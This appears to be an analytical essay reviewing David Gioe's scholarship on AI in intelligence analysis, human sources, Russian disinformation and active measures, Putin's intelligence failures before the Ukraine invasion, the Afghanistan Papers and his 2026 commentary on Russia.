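In the 2020 article, Gioe, Goodman and Stevens report a growing acceptance that artificial intelligence will improve intelligence analysis "if effectively harnessed", and they acknowledge that it may change the poor return on gathering ever more data. But they also write that "machines yield correlations; humans provide insight into causality." They say computer scientists may yet solve the problems of false positives and bias, but that for now agencies should combine analysts with algorithms and resist the grander promises of big data.

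That division of labour is the part of the article that later progress could most easily make outdated. One of the article's examples is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images. In 2018 the agency's director, Robert Cardillo, planned that by the end of the year it would apply AI and automation to every image it took in. A spokeswoman said that people would still do the critical thinking. Anthony Vinci, the agency's former chief technology officer, now wants to go much further.

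Vinci would make AI a full partner that collects, processes, analyses and delivers intelligence, according to Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026). Humans would mainly check its work, as senior analysts now check junior analysts' work. He expects that the United States and its adversaries will eventually use AI spies. In a discussion with Cardillo, described in Small Wars Journal's *AI, Autonomous Systems and Espionage* (2025), he said that machines would also consume intelligence, make decisions and become targets.

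Vinci and Gioe differ partly over what "revolution" means. Vinci, whose book is called *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*, divides the history of American intelligence into four periods, according to JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025). The first begins with the creation of the OSS, Donovan's wartime service, which was a new organisation rather than a new technology. Vinci therefore sets a lower standard for a revolution than Gioe and colleagues do.

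But Vinci's forecast would probably meet their standard too. If machines made the decisions, even intelligence's purpose of informing human decision-makers, which Gioe and colleagues found unchanged, would change. Vinci also thinks AI favours China over the United States, because China gathers all the information it can and then sifts it, while the United States collects to meet specific requirements and worries about its citizens' privacy. A lasting Chinese lead would change the relative capabilities of states.

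So far this is a prediction. Vinci's most striking current example is Salt Typhoon, a group of China-aligned hackers who broke into American telecommunications companies and, he says, took data from nearly every American's phone. This is evidence of vast collection through computer networks, which Gioe and his colleagues had already allowed for, but not of machines taking over analysis or decisions.

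Thomas Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human sources more important. Mulligan, now a researcher at RAND, spent about six years at the CIA, until 2014, and ran sources in Latin America for part of that time. Defense One (2026) noted that his argument goes against the common assumption that AI will diminish the role of human sources.

Mulligan gives three reasons why agencies will still need human sources. If AI makes good technical collection cheap enough for everyone, human sources can provide the advantage that technology no longer does. AI will also spread disinformation, so agencies will need sources whose reliability officers have tested over time. And if AI makes electronic communications unsafe, officers will return to older methods of passing material by hand. Mulligan's argument doesn't depend on the personal bond between officer and source,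 which was the basis of Gioe's case for human intelligence in 2017.

Mulligan doesn't expect human intelligence work to get easier. Security services can use AI to search through more camera footage and other data than any team of people could handle, which leaves officers less room for error. Dishonest sources can use it to invent plausible reports and forge documents, so human intelligence will bring in some of the disinformation it is supposed to correct. AI may also help expose dishonest sources. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field.

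He describes his three arguments as largely independent, so one can fail without undermining the others. But all three depend on officers being able to deal with sources without exposing them, and surveillance threatens that ability. Human sources could become both more valuable and much scarcer.

Mulligan answers that a security service can investigate everything a known or suspected intelligence officer does, but not every ordinary act in a city. He therefore wants better protection of officers' identities and a larger role for those who work without official cover, meaning they don't pose as diplomats or other government employees. This may work for a time, but officers with assumed identities are the most vulnerable to the biometric checks and online records that Gioe wrote about in 2017.

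## Russian disinformation, public commentary and editorial work

Gioe's British Academy project on intelligence services and social media covers disinformation (deliberately spread falsehoods) and the information environment (the media, networks and audiences through which people receive and judge information). He was to trace how Britain and the United States responded to Soviet disinformation during the Cold War, then use that history to develop policy for today. His main articles on the subject came out in 2019 and 2020, before the professorship began, and laid the groundwork for the project.

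### What is old and new in Russian methods

"Active measures" is the Soviet and Russian term for disinformation, forgery and other covert political influence. In 2020 Gioe, Richard Lovering and Tyler Pachesny published *The Soviet Legacy of Russian Active Measures*, which King's College London lists with the subtitle "New Vodka from Old Stills?" In *What would Winston do?*, a 2021 paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dobrowolski, Gioe and Herr write that the Russians have adjusted their tactics but that their strategy endures.

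Cold War descriptions of Soviet disinformation still fit Russian methods remarkably well. In 1981 the US State Department listed Moscow's methods as forged documents, rumours, front organisations, secret radio stations, control of foreign newspapers and the use of prominent people as collaborators. The German Marshall Fund's *The Active Measures Orchestra* notes that, with websites in place of radio stations, the passage could come from a recent study. *Beyond Propaganda* also finds close parallels between Soviet and current Russian aims and methods, though the technical means have changed.

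But this resemblance is weak evidence of inheritance, because almost any state that wanted to influence foreigners secretly would use rumours, forgeries and friendly journalists. Continuity of people and training would be better evidence, and Vladimir Putin's career in the KGB is an obvious example.

The main changes are in cost and reach. Dobrowolski and colleagues note that influencing voters abroad once took considerable resources but now takes an internet connection and some skill at communication. They give the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts and was active in both the 2016 American election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union. In *Disinformation diplomacy*, a British parliamentary committee similarly described the threat as old but its scale and sophistication as new.

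How useful the Cold War is as a guide depends on which of these matters more. Exposing forgeries was a sensible response then, and *Beyond Propaganda* recommends that journalists and security professionals revive it. But officials could spend weeks on one forged letter, and they can't do that for thousands of posts a day. The Atlantic Council paper concedes that it is hard to find and remove falsehoods quickly, and harder to do so without infringing free speech.

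### "Patching the social layer"

Specialists commonly divide cyberspace into three layers, the physical (cables and machines), the logical (software and protocols) and the social (the people who use them). In *Rebalancing Cybersecurity Imperatives* (2019), Gioe, Goodman and Wanless argue that the social layer is the most vulnerable and that governments neglect it. A secure network can deliver a false message intact. They think that technical experts' attention to the first two layers has led the public to confuse reliable transmission with reliable information, and that criminals, Russia and Islamic State have all exploited this confusion.

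Gioe and colleagues want civil society to repair its own weaknesses, much as a patch repairs a weakness in software. The later Atlantic Council paper emphasizes teaching people from primary school onwards to judge what they read online.

The comparison works well for fraud. If an employee gives away a password in response to a fake email, everyone can agree that something went wrong, and an employer can count how often it happens. Political belief is different because a voter who shares a misleading story may have their own reasons for the opinion it supports, and nobody has the authority to say what the corrected opinion should be. Gioe and his co-authors seem aware of this danger, and their Atlantic Council paper calls regulating the public's access to information "a slippery slope" that could make Western governments resemble their autocratic opponents.

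Finland is their model for media education. They acknowledge that its small, fairly homogeneous population and a language few foreigners speak make it harder to target. It is therefore hard to know how much of its resilience comes from its schools.

### Britain as a target

In *How Threat Actors are Manipulating the British Information Environment* (2020), Dobrowolski, Gioe and Wanless argue that Britain needs to update its regulation to deal with new threats. They look at manipulation during the EU referendum and manipulation connected to the politics of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies. The Gulf case shows that the problem isn't only Russian. The three also discussed their findings on RUSI's podcast *21st Century Propaganda*.

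They recommend cautious regulation of social media content, better civic education, and continuing research to inform and enforce electoral law. *Mind the Gaps*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, supports the general diagnosis, finding that Russian efforts in Britain have exploited political polarisation and gaps in regulation to weaken the country internally and reduce its standing abroad.

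One British case is typical of the evidence. After the terrorist attack at Westminster in March 2017, a Twitter account spread a photograph of a Muslim woman with the false claim that she was ignoring the victims. Gioe, Goodman and Wanless cite a Daily Telegraph report from November 2017 that traced the claim to a Russian account, and The Guardian's finding that more than 100 British news articles had quoted tweets by Russian trolls.

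This is reasonable evidence that Russians spread a falsehood and that some of their output reached people who had never used Twitter. It does not show whether anyone's opinion of Muslims changed. The people who shared the photograph may have been hostile already, and a researcher can't separate the post's effect from the views that led them to share it without knowing what they would have thought if they hadn't seen it.

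The Atlantic Council paper adds that foreign campaigns rarely stand alone, because they support and mix with domestic ones, and describes the domestic threat as arguably much larger. In a close vote with dozens of causes, it may be impossible to isolate the Russian contribution. *The Evolution of Russia's Influence Attempts in the UK*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that information on the effectiveness of Russian cyber operations in Britain is classified, which makes their effect harder to assess.

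Gioe and his co-authors nevertheless say that how the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) deal with influence operations could endanger democracy as much as a conventional military threat. There is much better evidence that influence operations take place than that they have effects this large.

Their proposed remedy is to extend the five countries' intelligence partnership into public life. Most Russian propaganda for foreigners is in English, so a campaign that appears in one of these countries can easily reach the others. They propose a centre where governments and companies would report new campaigns in real time, more closely aligned rules for platforms, and an exchange of liaison officers between the British and American cybersecurity agencies that deal with the public.

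The liaison officers would be cheap and could probably start work quickly. Common rules would be much harder to establish, and the authors admit that American regulation differs greatly from that of the other four countries. Five Eyes is also an imperfect model. Its agencies work together in secret and have trusted each other for decades, whereas countering disinformation means persuading millions of citizens. The authors themselves say that intelligence agencies are not well suited to that job.

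### Putin and the invasion of Ukraine

Gioe has also studied how well Russian intelligence informs the country's leader. Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld (2023), in *The autocrat’s intelligence paradox*, ask why Putin, a former KGB officer who ran its main successor, the FSB, used intelligence so badly before he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They argue that he is typical of autocrats, who depend on their secret services for survival and keep them close, but often struggle to use them for foreign policy.

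The problem starts with what Putin wants from his intelligence services. He has used them very effectively to control opponents at home and abroad, and Dylan and colleagues say his approach focuses on crushing dissent. The same system is poorly equipped to assess other countries dispassionately. Putin also has the final say, so if his officers are afraid to contradict him, they report his own mistakes back to him as intelligence. Dylan and colleagues therefore hold Putin himself responsible for what they call a catastrophic failure.

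War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* quotes a shorter version of the argument that Gioe and Huw Dylan had made in The Washington Post. They wrote that Putin had either ignored his advisers or created conditions in which they "only told him what he wanted to hear." The intelligence itself went wrong only in the second case, since his services may have done their job if he ignored good advice.

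The War on the Rocks article favours the second explanation. Its most vivid evidence is a scene from just before the invasion, when Putin publicly humiliated Sergey Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, until he agreed that Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine. The scene is good evidence that senior officials were afraid to disagree in public. But it doesn't show what Naryshkin's service had written in its secret reports, which a historian would need to choose between the two explanations.

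RUSI's *No War for Old Spies* treats the usual explanation, authoritarian rule, as conventional wisdom and instead blames Soviet attitudes too outdated for modern intelligence. The two explanations lead to different predictions because a younger generation of Russian officers might correct old habits but would still work for an autocrat.

Both accounts are plausible, and Dylan and colleagues place Putin alongside his Soviet predecessors. A fair test would compare autocracies that have no Soviet past with democracies. Democracies also make serious mistakes, and the American and British failure over Iraqi weapons shows that free debate does not always prevent them.

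### The Afghanistan Papers

In December 2019 The Washington Post published the "Afghanistan Papers", a collection of interviews in which senior American officials admitted to a government watchdog that they had doubted the war. The name recalled the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War published in 1971 after the analyst Daniel Ellsberg leaked it to The New York Times. Six weeks after the Post's publication, Gioe (2020) called the new papers "a resounding dud" in *The Afghanistan Papers and the Perils of Historical Analogy* and tried to explain why so few people cared.

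He accepts that the two cases have much in common. In both wars, officials were pessimistic in private and optimistic in public, and used misleading statistics to support their optimism. But he argues that the differences matter more, drawing on the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who warned policymakers about careless analogies.

The main difference was what ordinary Americans had at stake. The government drafted men to fight in Vietnam, and nearly 58,000 Americans died there, compared with about 2,300 in Afghanistan by the time he wrote. Less than one percent of the population was now serving. Attentive readers also learned little new from the papers, because the watchdog had published critical reports since at least 2008. In 2017 even Duffel Blog, a military satire site, had run a story in which the last 17 commanders all reported "real progress". The Post had obtained the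 documents through a freedom of information lawsuit, so the story had no insider who risked prison, as Ellsberg had.

As evidence of public indifference, Gioe notes that the Post was the only major newspaper to cover the testimony to Congress by the head of the watchdog that January. His three explanations are not equally convincing. He mentions that the leaks by Chelsea Manning in 2010 and Edward Snowden in 2013 attracted great attention, but America had no draft then either, so the absence of a draft can't be the whole reason. The presence or absence of a dramatic leaker fits all four cases better, and Snowden's files also contained a good deal that the public did not know.

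The strongest contrary view concerns the papers' importance more than their reception. Responsible Statecraft's *The Real Lesson from the Afghanistan Papers* (2019) argues that officials failed the public whether they lied to save face or sincerely believed that the war could be won. That failure is no less serious because it caused little outrage. Later, a review published by ISSF, a forum for historians of security, predicted that Craig Whitlock's book based on the papers would be an essential source on the war. "Dud" is a fair description of the papers as a news story, but not as an archive. Gioe would probably agree with much of both pieces, since he welcomed the documents as a historian and warned that they could still damage relations between the military and the public.

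Gioe himself compared Afghanistan to Vietnam. South Vietnam survived for two years after American troops left, and he wrote that the Afghan forces might last "a fraction of that time." Kabul fell in August 2021, before the withdrawal was complete.

### Commentary on Russia in autumn 2026

Gioe has warned about Russia in the press for years. Gioe and Goodman (2017) presented *The Intelligence Costs of Underestimating Russia* as a warning from history. Gioe has also written for Engelsberg Ideas with Kenneth Stolworthy, who directed the Russia Strategic Initiative at the US military's European Command.

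KCSI lists four items from September and October 2026. It calls one a Foreign Policy article and another a "CEPA Insight", which suggests that Gioe wrote both. It says The Dispatch, an American political magazine, and the Polish broadcaster TVP World "feature" him, which may just mean that they interviewed or quoted him. The summaries give each item's position or subject but little of its evidence.

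Others share the position of the Foreign Policy article "The West Is Sending Russia the Wrong Signals". Vytautas Leskevicius, a policy adviser at the Geopolitics and Security Studies Center, makes the fullest case for it in *Has Russia stopped fearing NATO?* (2026). He argues that Moscow escalates whenever it finds the consequences bearable, so Western promises of restraint do nothing to stop it. He criticises NATO's leader, Mark Rutte, for telling allies to keep calm while Russia sends drones into their territory and sabotages infrastructure.

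There is good evidence that the problem is growing. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Hybrid Warfare Activities in Europe* (2026) reports that such attacks have increased in number and severity since 2022. Burchell (2026), in *The Danger of Standing Still*, attributes the increase partly to an emboldened Russia and says Europe must punish Russia as well as build resilience. The education and regulation that Gioe and his co-authors recommended in 2020 and 2021 would make Western societies harder to manipulate but would not punish Russia.

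The strongest opposing case appears in The Nation (2026), which argues that the Russian threat to NATO is greatly exaggerated. It points out that commentators say both that Russia is exhausted by its war with a much smaller neighbour and that it could attack NATO within a few years, and argues that these claims cannot both be true. It adds that if Putin did escalate, it would be out of fear or desperation. On that view, tougher signals could make matters worse.

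The Nation's argument has some force against Gioe. His King's profile links to news of a 2022 analysis which forecast that the war would probably leave Russia worse off than when Putin came to power. But the argument works much better against predictions of invasion than against warnings about sabotage. A country too weak to invade Poland can still pay someone to burn down a warehouse, and sabotage attracts weak states because it is cheap.

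It is less clear that stronger signals would work. The Congressional Research Service finds that Russian agencies have adapted to sanctions and expulsions of their officers. The record so far does not show whether those penalties were too light or whether penalties do not deter this kind of activity. In *No Magic Bullet to End Russian Sabotage*, Soldatov and Borogan (2026) doubt that any simple response exists and look to the Cold War for lessons, as Gioe does in his British Academy project.

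The Dispatch item, "From Russia With Impunity", is about conspiracy charges that the US Justice Department had just unsealed against five men accused of working for Russia. The title suggests that Russia faces too few consequences for such operations. Charges are allegations until a court tests them, and they are a weak deterrent if US authorities cannot arrest the accused.

The CEPA piece "Russia's Rage Fixes on the British" argues that Russian anger over Britain's support for Ukraine is about more than the damage done in the war. The simplest contrary explanation is that Moscow resents Britain for arming Russia's enemy. In *You've No Idea How Much Russia Hates Britain*, Andy Pryce, a former British diplomat, says that the Kremlin chose Britain as a villain because it thinks Britain matters, and that it uses theatrical threats to make escalation feel normal. One way to test these explanations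 would be to compare how Russian media treat other countries that give Ukraine similar help.

On TVP World, Gioe discussed whether Western intelligence cooperation can survive Trump's America. He had already defended that cooperation in The Insider. Savill's doubts about American reliability remain the strongest argument against his position.

### Editorial work

*Great Power Cyber Competition* (2024), which Gioe edited with Margaret W. Smith, considers how major powers compete through computer networks and the information environment. Smith is a serving US Army cyber officer with a doctorate in public policy. The subtitle, *Competing and Winning in the Information Environment*, implies that a country can win such a contest, a more ambitious aim than the resilience that Gioe's earlier articles recommended.

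As co-editor, he shares responsibility for the book's scope and choice of contributors, but each chapter's arguments are those of its writers. Neither King's nor KCSI lists an editorial post for him at an academic journal.
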